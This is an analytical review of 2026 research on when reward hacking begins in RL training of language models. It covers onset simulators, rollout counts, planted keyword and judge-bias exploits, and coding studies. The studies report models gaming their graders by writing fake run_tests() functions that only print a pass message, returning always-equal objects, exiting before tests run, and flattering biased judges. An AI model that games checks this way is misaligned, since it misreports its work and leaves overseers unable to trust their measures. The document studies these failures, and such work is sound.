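The recipe with the low learning rate lowers both average errors, because the simulator and the real runs all had zero error there. Without it, the errors are 12.9 per cent for the simulator and 26.9 per cent for the five runs. Beating five real runs is also less impressive than it sounds, because each group of five has its own random error and the comparison adds the two together. A predictor that always gave the centre of all ten runs would have an error of roughly half the gap between the two groups, or about 12 per cent. The simulator's error is about the same, so most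 of it is probably random variation between runs.

The simulator has less of an advantage for a developer who wants to stop training safely before hacking begins. For this case, Deng and colleagues score predictions of the step by which 20 per cent of runs have reached onset, penalising late predictions four times as heavily as early ones. The simulator's loss was 7.9 per cent, against 8.3 per cent for five real runs. On the recipe with 32 rollouts per prompt, its loss was 14.4 per cent, against 3.8 per cent for the real runs.

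The ten small reference runs took about 133 A100 hours, less than three runs of the larger model. But the simulator only works for prompts from the same pool, and it needs reference runs with labelled hacks, so it can't be used to predict an exploit that nobody has identified.

#### Choosing a better prompt order

The researchers also designed prompt orders by hand to delay hacking, used the simulator to pick four promising ones, and trained real models on them. On average, onset came 96.6 per cent later than with the four simple orders. Runs that never reached onset count as reaching it at their last step, so the true delay was longer if there were any such runs. Across all eight orders, the simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

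The amount of training before hacking took over nearly doubled, but coding ability improved much less. Clean accuracy, the share of answers that were correct without hacking, was 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms when measured before onset. For a model that solved 30 per cent of problems, that would mean solving about 31.4 per cent.

The simulator also estimates how strongly hacking on each prompt spreads to others. With the Lazy loophole, wrong algorithms that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first. Answers that wrote out the example results were much rarer but eventually took over, probably because copying the examples works on every prompt, while a wrong algorithm passes only where it happens to fit them. One of the top-ranked answers, for a grid-colouring problem, returned the right number for three particular grid sizes and zero for everything else.

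### More rollouts, or just more samples?

Deng and colleagues also varied the number of rollouts per prompt and found that more rollouts can make onset come earlier. They measured onset in training steps, so going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt would reduce the total number of rollouts before onset only if onset came in less than a quarter as many steps.

The formula for average amplification, $p\sqrt{G-1}$, gives a rough idea of what to expect. The figures in the table are calculated, not measured. They assume that onset comes at step 90 with 16 rollouts per prompt, that the whole wait before onset is spent on amplification, and that this wait is inversely proportional to $\sqrt{G-1}$.

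| Rollouts per prompt | Rollouts per step | Expected onset | Rollouts used by then | Onset needed to match 16 rollouts per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | step 90 | 23,040 | step 90 |
| 32 | 512 | step 63 | 32,256 | step 45 |
| 64 | 1,024 | step 44 | 45,056 | step 22 or 23 |

For runs with 64 rollouts per prompt to reach onset after as many total rollouts as the smaller groups, hacking would have to take over by about step 23. By then the policy has seen only about 360 of the 992 prompts and has had about a dozen updates at the full learning rate, which it reaches at step 10. Hacking seems unlikely to take over that early, so the larger groups probably need more rollouts to reach onset.

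The advantage of larger groups could be even smaller. The optimiser in these runs, AdamW, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so doubling the average gradient does not necessarily double how far the policy moves. Finding the exploit sooner would also add little if the starting rate of 0.09 per cent is close to the rate of successful hacks. At that rate, going from 256 to 1,024 rollouts per step shortens the average wait for the first hack from about five steps to about two.

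The simulator gives some indirect support for the amplification formula. It averages advantages within each group, so a lone exploit gets the same push, $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, as in the formula. The researchers fitted it only to runs with 16 rollouts per prompt, yet its predicted median onset was off by 8.5 per cent for 64 rollouts and 19.3 per cent for 32. If the number of rollouts affected onset very differently, we would expect larger errors, at least for 64.

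Variation between seeds and differences in prompt order make the effect of rollouts harder to measure. For the recipe with 32 rollouts, the medians of two groups of five runs differed by 40 per cent on average, more than the drop from step 90 to step 63 in the table. Among the eight test recipes, the two with more rollouts shared one random prompt order, and the only recipe with 16 rollouts in that order used the lower learning rate. Prompt order alone can shift onset a lot, so a comparison within these eight recipes mixes its effect with that of rollouts.

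A cleaner test would hold the total at 1,024 rollouts per step, for example by comparing 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each against 16 prompts with 64 rollouts each. If onset came at the same step in both, the benefit would come from the extra samples and not from larger groups.

### Temperature and entropy

These experiments varied only one direct control on exploration, the number of rollouts. Every run used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. The top-p setting limits sampling at each step to the most likely tokens that together hold 95 per cent of the probability. The listed settings include no entropy bonus.

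Together these settings rule out a lot of behaviour. If the policy is choosing between two tokens and the less likely one has a 10 per cent chance at a temperature of 1, its chance falls to about 4 per cent at 0.7. The other token then holds more than 95 per cent, so the sampler discards the less likely one (assuming it applies the temperature first, as is usual). The same happens whenever the likelier of two tokens has more than about 89 per cent at a temperature of 1.

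An exploit that starts with such a token can't appear until other updates make that token more likely, no matter how many rollouts the run uses. At temperature 1, the sampler would pick the 10 per cent token about one time in ten. Temperature could therefore have a much larger effect on onset than the number of rollouts, but we can't tell from the 325 runs whether it does.

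## Planted exploits of known rarity

In the coding runs, the exploit's starting frequency depended on Qwen3. Researchers have more control if they plant the exploit themselves. They pick a harmless behaviour, add a bonus for it to the reward, and record when the policy starts using it. Two groups did this in May and June 2026. One rewarded a model for using a particular word, and the other gave a judge model a known bias.

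### A secret reward for one word

Jessica Li's experiments for Prime Intellect used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model from Meta. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128, and the prompts asked for a short piece of prose. The reward combined a visible part, for doing what the prompt asked, with a hidden part, for a word that the prompt never mentioned as a goal:

$$R = (1-w)\,V + w\,H$$

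$V$ is the visible score, $H$ is 1 if the response contains the secret word and 0 if it doesn't, and $w$ is the weight on the hidden part.

In most runs the secret word was "silver" and each prompt included a checklist. One prompt asked for a response about the benefits of exercise that met nine conditions, such as exactly five sentences, no commas, no capital letters, and the word "energy" at least twice. A program checked each condition and looked for the secret word, so nobody had to judge whether a response was a hack.

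A response can mention silver and still meet the whole checklist, whereas a fake `run_tests()` replaces the solution. The keyword runs therefore measure how quickly a rewarded behavior spreads, which is not quite the same as how quickly a policy stops attempting the task.

#### Starting frequency

To vary the rarity of the exploit, the researchers dropped the checklist and asked for a story about an ancient forest. They chose six words, some natural in such a story and some odd, and did a separate run for each.

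| Secret word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

"Tuesday" was still becoming more common when its run ended, so it would probably have passed one half soon afterwards. Prime Intellect concludes that a low starting frequency, however low, slows an exploit down but doesn't stop it. The table supports this down to about one story in 600, the rarest case they tried.

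The frequencies of the rare words are uncertain. All six percentages are whole multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers counted words in 640 stories. If so, they saw "Tuesday" once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One occurrence in 640 stories is consistent with a true frequency of 0.004 to 0.87 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), so we can't be sure which of the three was rarest.

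Prime Intellect describes the relationship as log-linear above 1 per cent, with each doubling of the frequency bringing the onset three to five steps earlier, and flatter below that. The first claim fits the table, but the second fits only "copper" and "ocean", whose onsets are a step apart. Going from "copper" to "Tuesday" halves the measured frequency and adds more than 55 steps, so the curve seems to get steeper for rare words.

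To estimate roughly how much steeper the relationship is, suppose training adds a fixed amount to a word's log-odds at every step. "Midnight" starts at log-odds of −4.14 and takes 18 steps to reach zero, a probability of one half. "Forgotten" starts at −2.47 and takes 11, so both gain about 0.23 per step. At that rate "ocean" would take 24 steps, "copper" 25 and "Tuesday" 28. "Ocean" and "copper" actually took about 20 steps longer, and "Tuesday" more than 70 steps longer.

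Waiting for the word to first appear accounts for only a small part of the delay. With 128 stories per step, a word with a frequency of 0.16 per cent should appear within about six steps on average. After that, it will still be missing from about four steps in five, and those steps do not reinforce it. Most of the delay seems to come from this occasional, weak reinforcement, though a true frequency well below the estimate would also lengthen the wait for "Tuesday".

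These runs didn't vary temperature or the number of rollouts, but the table gives a rough idea of what extra rollouts could do. In a run on "copper" with five times as many stories per step, the word would appear about as often per step as in the "midnight" run. Its starting rate would still be further from one half, so the run would probably need at least the 18 steps that "midnight" took. Those 18 steps would use 11,520 stories, against 5,760 in the actual "copper" run. This agrees with the earlier estimate that larger samples reduce the number of steps before onset but not the total number of rollouts.

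The words differ in more than frequency. When the researchers rewarded "Tuesday", nine other tracked words shifted by more than 5 percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The policy had apparently moved from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a named weekday is less out of place. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else, because a forest story can easily include a copper key. The policy may therefore have been slow to learn "Tuesday" partly because it had to learn a different kind of story.

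#### Difficulty of the visible task

With "silver" as the secret word, the researchers kept the prompt and the hidden reward the same and changed how the checklist produced the visible score.

| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions must hold | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest condition counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
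| Any one condition is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all conditions | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven conditions | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The hidden reward came to dominate fastest where the visible score could not improve, either because it was already perfect or because it was out of reach. Prime Intellect explains this as a competition between gradients. Each rollout gives the algorithm very little information, roughly whether it beat its group, and that information has to reflect both rewards. If the policy can still improve on the visible task, most of the information is about that task. Otherwise, it is mostly about the hidden reward. The researchers count this among the conditions for hacking.

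For example, suppose $w$ is 0.2 and one response in a group of 16 contains "silver". If all 16 have the same visible score, that score cancels out, and the response with "silver" gets an advantage of 3.87 whether the shared score is 0 or 1. If the visible scores instead have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the response with "silver" has an average visible score, its reward exceeds the group mean by the same amount, but the larger spread of rewards reduces its advantage to 2.0. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the advantage falls to 1.1.

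In this calculation, the two rewards compete because of the division by the standard deviation. The rewards are added together, so without rescaling their average gradients would also add, and progress on the checklist would not reduce the gradient toward "silver". Optimisers like AdamW also rescale updates, which has a similar effect. "Budget" therefore fairly describes GRPO with a rescaling optimiser, but it may not apply to every training method.

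Some of the results fit the theory poorly. The average over all conditions improved by 0.28, compared with 0.18 in the seven-condition version, yet "silver" became dominant 19 steps sooner. The formula also doesn't explain why an impossible task should lead to hacking 9 to 13 steps earlier than a trivial one. These differences could be due to chance, since Prime Intellect reports one onset per setting. If the settings had no effect, there would still be a one in ten chance that hacking started earlier in the three stuck settings than in the two improvable ones.

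Prime Intellect also cites a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that hacked more slowly, and suggests that the larger model had more to gain from the visible task. Without a system message, however, hacking took off at almost the same step in both models, 66 for the larger and 64 for the smaller.

Models that learned to cheat on their own provide some support for the competition account. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, two models began cheating when the true reward stopped rising, as the account predicts. Two others began when the true reward fell, which is harder to interpret because the cheating could have caused the fall.

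#### A rule that should have blocked the exploit

The researchers then added a rule that the response could not contain the letter "v". "Silver" breaks this rule, so a response that used the exploit could no longer get full marks, yet hacking became stronger. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the rule capped the visible score. Once that score stopped rising, only the hidden reward was left to pursue.

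The penalty for breaking the rule was also small. If the visible score is the average of ten conditions, breaking one lowers the reward by $(1-w)/10$, while the secret word adds $w$. Using the word therefore raises the total reward whenever $w$ is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A response that already contains "every" or "have" has broken the rule, so adding "silver" brings no further penalty. A developer who adds a check against a known exploit therefore needs to compare the penalty with the bonus and test whether honest responses can still pass.

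#### The variance peak

In every run where the model hacked the reward, the within-group variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of takeoff, when 34 to 58 per cent of responses contained "silver". Their share had stayed near zero for a while, then climbed to about half over roughly 20 steps. Once the share passed half, the variance fell back towards zero as the responses became alike.

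Prime Intellect treats the peak as evidence for the gradient account, since the signal is strongest when the hack takes off. But the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of responses that earn it. This variance is largest when $p$ is one half, and the researchers define takeoff as the point where $p$ passes one half. The peak and takeoff must therefore coincide in any run where the word spreads, whatever made it spread.

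The rise in variance before the peak is more useful to a developer who already knows what the exploit looks like. When the exploit rate is 5 per cent, the variance is already about a fifth of its maximum. If the log-odds grow by 0.23 per step, as they did for "midnight", the rate would reach one half about 13 steps later.

#### How far the keyword results go

These results come from a company's blog post that was not peer reviewed, and they cover only a very small model and an exploit unrelated to the task. The company used the post to launch a programme of free training credits. The post doesn't report variation between random seeds, although each run cost less than a dollar and took under half an hour. The broad effect of frequency is probably real, because the onsets range from 11 steps to more than 100, but the ordering of the difficulty settings is much less certain.

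Arbitrary rewards for words do occur in commercial training. OpenAI's ChatGPT models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the company found a reward signal that scored answers naming such creatures above otherwise similar answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes removing that signal and filtering creature words out of the training data. If the answers in a group are otherwise similar, a small bonus for a word can decide which of them training reinforces, much as "silver" did when the visible score was stuck.

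### Judges with planted biases

When no program can check an answer, developers often have a judge model score it against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. A policy can then exploit biases in the judge's scoring, which are harder to identify precisely than a missing test.

In the June 2026 experiments, researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions from HealthBench and instructions with checkable constraints from VerInstruct. A 27-billion-parameter model scored each response against the rubric. A second, biased judge, built on the same model, added a bonus of up to 0.5 when the response showed a particular habit the researchers had chosen. The policy trained on the biased score, and the researchers used the unbiased score to see how much of the reward was genuine. When two of them graded a sample of responses by hand, their scores differed from the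 unbiased score by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They tested four habits:

- Self-praise, such as a closing remark that the answer meets the user's needs.
- Favoured wording, which was "feel free" in the medical answers and words like "empower" in the instruction tasks.
- A warm or reassuring closing tone.
- A rigid three-part format.

They dated the onset to the point when the average gap between biased and unbiased scores and the share of top-scoring responses that showed the habit had both reached their thresholds. They tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent). They used the most common onset among the twelve combinations as the reference, and the earliest and latest as its range.

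| Habit | Task | Onset (step) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | Medical | 68 | 68–79 |
| "Feel free" | Medical | 91 | 91–95 |
| "Empower" | Instructions | 116 | 115–161 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 301 | 301–443 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 460–466 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 478–492 |
| Warm tone | Instructions | none | |
| Three-part format | Medical | none | |

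Whether and how quickly the policy learned an exploit depended as much on the task as on the exploit. A warm closing was the exploit it learned fastest on medical questions, but it never learned to use one on instruction tasks during the standard length of training, even though the judge rewarded it in both cases. The researchers attribute the difference to rarity, since warm closings are ordinary in medical advice and unusual in replies to formatting instructions. They expect that much longer training would have uncovered both missing exploits, but they did not test this.

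#### Discoverability and exploitability

The researchers distinguish a habit's discoverability, which is how soon the policy starts to use it for reward, from its exploitability, which is how fast it spreads after that.

They link a habit's discoverability to how much it overlaps with doing the task well, which they measure with an odds ratio over the first 30 or 60 training steps. A ratio above 1 means the habit and genuine success tend to occur together, a ratio of 1 means they are unrelated, and a ratio below 1 means the habit is more common in poor answers. They report that habits with lower odds ratios took longer to discover.

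This is to be expected, because the bonus has to outweigh any honest reward the habit loses. Suppose responses with the habit average 0.6 on the honest rubric and the others average 0.8. A bonus of 0.5 puts the habit 0.3 ahead, while a bonus of 0.3 puts it only 0.1 ahead. If the habit instead came with better answers, honest reward would already favour it, and the bonus would add to that. "Silver" was neutral in most of the keyword runs, so it competed with the visible task only for influence over the update, whereas honest reward directly discourages a habit that goes with poor answers.

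The researchers reran two of the exploits with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0.

| Exploit | Bonus | Odds ratio, first 30 steps | Onset (step) | Spread after reaching 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-part format, instructions | 0.3 | 0.93 | 316 | 140 steps to 30% |
| | 0.5 | 1.01 | 301 | 140 steps to 30% |
| | 1.0 | 1.07 | 262 | 143 steps to 30% |
| "Feel free", medical | 0.3 | 0.77 | 133 | 29 steps to 60% |
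| | 0.5 | 0.78 | 91 | 18 steps to 60% |
| | 1.0 | 0.81 | 70 | 20 steps to 60% |

Within each exploit, the onset came earlier as the odds ratio rose, as the researchers claim. But the bonus rose at the same time, and a bigger bonus would bring the onset forward on its own. The claim holds up less well across the two exploits. The three-part format had the higher odds ratio at every bonus, yet its onset was two to four times later. Over the first 60 steps, the order matched the prediction at a bonus of 0.5 but not at 0.3 or 1.0. The exploits belong to different tasks, so their odds ratios may be hard to compare, but the odds ratio alone doesn't predict onset.

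The researchers' measure of onset also mixes discovery with spread. They count a habit as discovered only once it appears in at least 15 per cent of top-scoring responses, so a habit that spreads slowly gets a late onset even if the policy first produced it early. The three-part format reached 20 per cent at about step 170 and took another 140 steps to reach 30 per cent, so its late onset reflects slow spread as well as late discovery.

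The evidence on exploitability is more convincing. More than tripling the bonus made no difference to how fast the three-part format spread, and "feel free" spread only somewhat more slowly at the smallest bonus. The researchers conclude that the limit on speed is how hard the habit is for the policy to produce. A rigid structure requires consistent choices through the whole response, whereas a stock phrase is only a few tokens. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributes too, because a larger bonus spreads the rewards out more, so the advantage doesn't grow proportionally.

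Reducing the weight of a judge's bias may delay an exploit without preventing it. In these runs, cutting the bonus from 1.0 to 0.3 delayed "feel free" by 63 steps and the format by 54, but the policy still learned both.

### Rarity and run length

"No rarity floor" is consistent with two exploits never appearing, because whether an exploit is too rare to be found depends on how long training lasts. One of the keyword runs produced about 12,800 responses. A behaviour with a steady frequency of one in 100,000 would have had a 12 per cent chance of appearing in a run of that size, so the run would usually have looked safe. A run as long as R1-Zero's would almost certainly have contained the behaviour. A short test run is therefore weak evidence about rare exploits in a long one, unless it samples the policy far more heavily.

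A task on which the policy can still improve has a similar effect. In the "silver" runs, the slowest setting took about twice as many steps as the fastest, and the word's rate passed one half in all five. Rarity made a larger difference in the forest stories, where the slowest word took at least nine times as long as "forgotten". The comparison is rough because the two sets of runs used different prompts, but it suggests that keeping the honest task learnable delays the exploit without making a loophole safe.

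In the forest stories, little besides the secret word distinguished a high-reward response, so the word's frequency largely determined the onset. This was not the case in the coding runs of Deng and colleagues, where exploits also competed with correct solutions. The judge experiments suggest that a developer who wants to estimate an onset from samples of the untrained policy would also need to know how easily the policy can repeat the exploit once training rewards it.

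## What the first exploits in a training run look like

The sampling argument assumes that the first exploit appears by chance. Each rollout has a small probability $p$ of containing one, and training on other behaviour mostly leaves $p$ unchanged or lowers it. But if training also teaches the policy about its grader, $p$ could rise before any exploit has earned a reward, and extra rollouts would then matter less. Three studies from 2026 examined the period before exploits become common.

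### Early exploits with no plan behind them

EleutherAI's researchers used GPT-OSS-20b, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model from OpenAI, and about 1,200 programming problems with flawed graders. The problems cover 26 types of exploit, and each grader has a flaw that only one type can use. For example, one grader skips its tests if the submitted code contains a magic string, and another leaves the expected answers in variables that the submission can read. A second, secure grader checks each answer, and an answer counts as an exploit if it passes the first grader but fails the second. Every prompt includes a hint with enough information to use the flaw.

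The researchers trained the model on 14 types of exploit and tested it on ten others. They used supervised fine-tuning, which let them run more experiments and gave a more predictable learning curve. In EleutherAI's attempts with reinforcement learning, unprompted models had hardly learned to hack. Because the model imitated example exploits and never received a reward, the experiment can show what exploits look like while they are rare, but not how long reinforcement learning would take to find them.

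They measured the exploit rate by sampling answers from checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and also estimated it by importance sampling.

| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.031% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |
| 100 | 44% | 110% |
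| 228 | 61% | 110% |

Four types of exploit did not appear until checkpoint 25. The researchers tested for them with 64 answers to each of 62 problems, or about 4,000 answers per checkpoint, so the true rate at earlier checkpoints could still have been as high as 0.08 per cent. Most of the late types were more complicated than the early ones, though one needed only a validator function that always returns "true".

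#### Why importance sampling missed them

This method starts the original model's responses with the first few words of reasoning from the donor, a copy that the researchers fine-tuned on exploits. The donor's training examples contained no reasoning, so the researchers expected its reasoning to stay natural for the original model while still steering towards exploits. The researchers then weight each result by how likely the original model was to produce those opening words, compared with the donor.

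Let $y_i$ be the opening used in attempt $i$, with probability $p(y_i)$ under the original model and $q(y_i)$ under the donor. Let $E_i$ be 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. The estimate from $m$ attempts is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Averaged over many repetitions, this equals the true rate, as long as the donor can produce every opening that the original model can. But a single estimate can be far too low. Suppose the original model has two routes to an exploit:

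- It opens with a plan to cheat once in ten million responses, and 4 per cent of those responses end in an exploit. The donor nearly always opens this way.
- It opens with an ordinary line of reasoning in 10 per cent of responses, and 0.3 per cent of those end in an exploit. The donor opens this way once in 1,000 responses.

Almost all of the original model's exploits come from the second route, and the true rate is about 0.03 per cent. But 1,000 attempts with the donor's openings have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including an exploit from that route, so the estimate will nearly always be about four in a billion. When such an exploit does appear, its weight is so large that the estimate jumps to about 10 per cent.

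EleutherAI's results look much like this. At checkpoint 1, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low, and between checkpoints 6 and 15 it fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose. Some later estimates were above 100 per cent, which is impossible for a rate. An error this large could badly mislead a developer. In a run of 5.3 million rollouts, like R1-Zero's, the estimate at checkpoint 1 implies a 1.6 per cent chance of seeing any exploit, while the measured rate implies about 1,500 exploits.

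The researchers then searched the reasoning behind the measured exploits for words like "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word in three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, 35 of 56 at checkpoint 15 and 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44. When a word did appear, it typically came 99 per cent of the way through the reasoning at checkpoint 6 and 41 per cent of the way through at checkpoint 44. The donor's openings steered towards cheating from the first words, so they did not reproduce how most early exploits came about.

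The researchers set aside hard-coded answers and programs that exhaust the grader's resources, because these often came from poor code. They say the remaining early exploits looked accidental, but a word search can miss a plan phrased in other words. The hints also make intent hard to judge, because a model may treat a hint as part of the specification. Of the two exploits seen at checkpoint 1, one adds the magic string to the code and the other adds a parameter that the grader fills in with the answer. Both could easily have come about this way.

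The estimates were too low, but their trend over the first few checkpoints predicted which exploits would become common. Ranking the exploits by this trend put all six that later exceeded a rate of 10 per cent above the ten that didn't. The researchers acknowledge that this was an easy test, because eight of the ten came from models that had not trained on exploits. Even so, the result suggests that deliberate exploits were becoming more likely while most observed exploits were still accidental.

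### Failed attempts, retreat and rebound

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, did use reinforcement learning. They adapted the `run_tests()` environment and used GRPO to train two small models on medium and hard LeetCode problems: Microsoft's 4-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini and Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They chose models from late 2024, before developers routinely used reinforcement learning with automatic graders, so that any hacking would come from their own training. The models went through three phases:

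1. In roughly the first ten steps, a large share of rollouts defined their own `run_tests()`. Most of these failed because the function contained real checks that the model's own solution could not pass.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the policy mostly tried to solve the problems, and it seldom succeeded.
3. After about step 25, it went back to writing `run_tests()`, but now the function just printed a message saying that the tests had passed. These rollouts earned full reward and soon dominated.

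Both models showed this pattern with all five random seeds. After training, Phi hacked 99.9 per cent of the test problems and Llama 78.9 per cent. Without access to the test function, Phi solved only 1.2 per cent of problems and Llama 1.9 per cent, while copies trained without the loophole solved 15.2 and 6.8 per cent respectively.

Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but at least one of their examples looks more like ordinary testing. At step 5, Llama wrote a solution to a problem about recovering an array from a shuffled list, followed by a test function that checks the three worked examples from the LeetCode problem against their correct answers. The solution wrongly returns an empty list for the first example, so that check fails, and a model trying to cheat would have little reason to include it.

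Training could turn real tests into fake ones without the model planning it. Among rollouts that define `run_tests()`, those with weaker checks earn full reward more often because they pass more wrong solutions, so training reinforces them. The weakest check is just a print statement. A failed rewrite earns 0.5, the same as any other wrong answer that compiles, so training mainly discourages rewriting when another rollout in the group passes.

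*Steering RL Training* reports some evidence for this route. In one experiment, a perfect detector excluded every successful hack from the updates. The policy still defined `run_tests()` more and more often, and the trained models hacked in 0.9 per cent of answers, compared with about zero in models trained without the loophole. A correct solution that includes its own test function still earns full reward, so training can reinforce writing that function without ever rewarding a hack.

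Wu and Tang suggest that solving problems in the second phase helped the policy find the better exploit by teaching it what kind of output passes. They did not test this separately. Lenient test functions may instead have been rare at first and taken about 25 steps to spread.

The researchers tested why the policy gave up on honest solving. On easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them legitimately and never went back to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer, did. The researchers then limited the number of correct rollouts that could count towards each update, with limits from 50 down to 10. In both models, lower limits shortened the honest phase and made successful hacking start earlier. This supports the earlier argument that exploits grow faster when they have little competition from correct solutions, and it isolates the effect better than changing the problem set does.

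Internal signals don't settle whether the later hacking was deliberate. Wu and Tang compared each model's activations on pairs of sentences, one describing a shortcut and the other describing proper work. The resulting signal rose with the hack rate, while similar signals for deception and awareness of evaluation rose less or inconsistently. They conclude that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking. But the shortcut sentences they give as examples all describe gaming a metric, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem, so the signal could reflect either a plan to fool the grader or a preference for an easy route.

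A similar dip appeared in larger models. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe several long runs in which the policy learned to hack, its reward fell almost to zero, and it then learned to hack again more robustly. The clearest case was a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. Unlike Phi and Llama, these policies were hacking successfully before the dip, so failed attempts can't explain it. The researchers have no explanation and think the dip may just be a training fault.

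### What the policy learns about its grader

In the third study, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) examined whether a policy learns about a grader's weaknesses before it exploits them often. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a 14-billion-parameter coding model, on competitive programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite. Three loopholes allowed wrong programs to pass. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before the tests ran, or add a configuration file that changed the reported results. The researchers measured true performance with a complete test suite, and the prompts mentioned neither the tests nor the loopholes.

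To measure what the policy had learned, the researchers used a fixed set of problems and candidate solutions, including known exploits. At each checkpoint they asked the model three questions about each candidate:

- Does it solve the task?
- Would a limited test suite accept it, and what might the suite miss?
- Is there a specific way it could pass the tests while failing the task?

Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The model passed the researchers' threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting what the tests would accept at step 47, and for explaining exploits at step 103. Sustained hacking, which the researchers defined as a hack rate of at least 25 per cent at two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164. The true pass rate peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent.

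They combined the three scores into one number, the share of known exploits for which the model scored at least 4 on every question. This share predicted well when sustained hacking would start. At 15 per cent, it was more than 60 steps away, at 35 per cent about 40, and at 55 per cent about 20. The share also gave information about later hacking that the current hack rate did not. Checkpoints with a hack rate under 5 per cent but a high share reached a hack rate of 37 per cent 20 steps later, while those with a hack rate of 15 to 30 per cent but a low share reached 25 per cent.

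These are strong forecasts, but the checkpoints came from training with the same three loopholes, so it is less clear how well the method would work elsewhere. The method also needs examples of the exploits in advance. A high share doesn't always mean more hacking. In one comparison, an instruction-tuned Llama model had the highest share of any model, 82 per cent, but hacked in only 48 per cent of rollouts, a lower rate than the other instruction-tuned models.

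A model can learn about the grader before hacking becomes common but after its first exploit. In one case, the model produced an always-equal object at step 40, more than 60 steps before its explanations of exploits passed the threshold. At that point, it treated the object in its reasoning as a correct way to match the target. By step 140, it reasoned that the object did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. The share of known exploits that the model defended as correct in its reasoning fell from 82 per cent at step 40 to 14 per cent at step 200.

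The early exploits may therefore have come first, with the understanding developing as training rewarded them. If so, the combined score predicts hacking because both follow from the same rewards. The researchers found that removing the associated directions from the model's activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed accuracy on a separate coding test. This suggests that the understanding helps sustain hacking, but not that it produces the first exploit.

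The evidence for learned search is stronger once a policy has started hacking. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and closed two of the three loopholes for each copy. Within 60 steps, each copy was hacking mainly through the remaining loophole, at rates between 49 and 61 per cent. The model's explanations of that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before it started using the exploit more often.

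In another test, they trained a copy on the complete test suite for 80 steps, which cut its hack rate from 40 to 3 per cent. When they restored the flawed suite, the copy returned to sustained hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Some of this speed comes from starting at 3 per cent. Going from 3 to 25 per cent in 22 steps means the log-odds rose by about 0.11 per step. At that rate, an exploit that started at one in 10,000 would reach 25 per cent in about 75 steps, still less than half of the original 164.

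### Chance, search and extra rollouts

Most likely, the policy finds its first exploits by chance and learns to look for more once they earn reward. In the simplest environments, chance and reinforcement may be enough to explain exploitation without a learned search for exploits. Deng and colleagues' simulator predicted the onset of exploitation quite well using only random draws of behaviour and learned rules for how behaviour spreads between prompts, although those rules could also reflect some learning about the grader.

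Ordinary training on coding problems with a sound grader doesn't seem to teach a policy to hack. Models trained without the loophole hacked only 2.5 and 1.9 per cent of the test problems when Wu and Tang gave them access to the test function. The rate in *Steering RL Training* was about zero. A longer or more varied training history might have a different effect, since *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* found that a late checkpoint of one model was more consistent than an early one in following hints about how to earn reward.

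If the policy finds its first exploit by pure chance, four times as many rollouts per step should cut the wait to a quarter, as in the earlier calculations. The saving is smaller if the policy is learning about the grader. For example, if the exploit's frequency starts at one in a million and grows by 10 per cent per step before any exploit earns a reward, the expected total number of exploits reaches one at about step 63 with 256 rollouts per step, and at about step 48 with 1,024. The extra rollouts save only 15 steps because most of the wait is the time the policy takes to learn.

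Accidental exploits come from ordinary variation in code, such as a weak test or an unusual parameter, so a moderately higher temperature should produce more of them. Random changes to individual tokens probably help much less with exploits that require the policy to work out the grader's flaw by reasoning.

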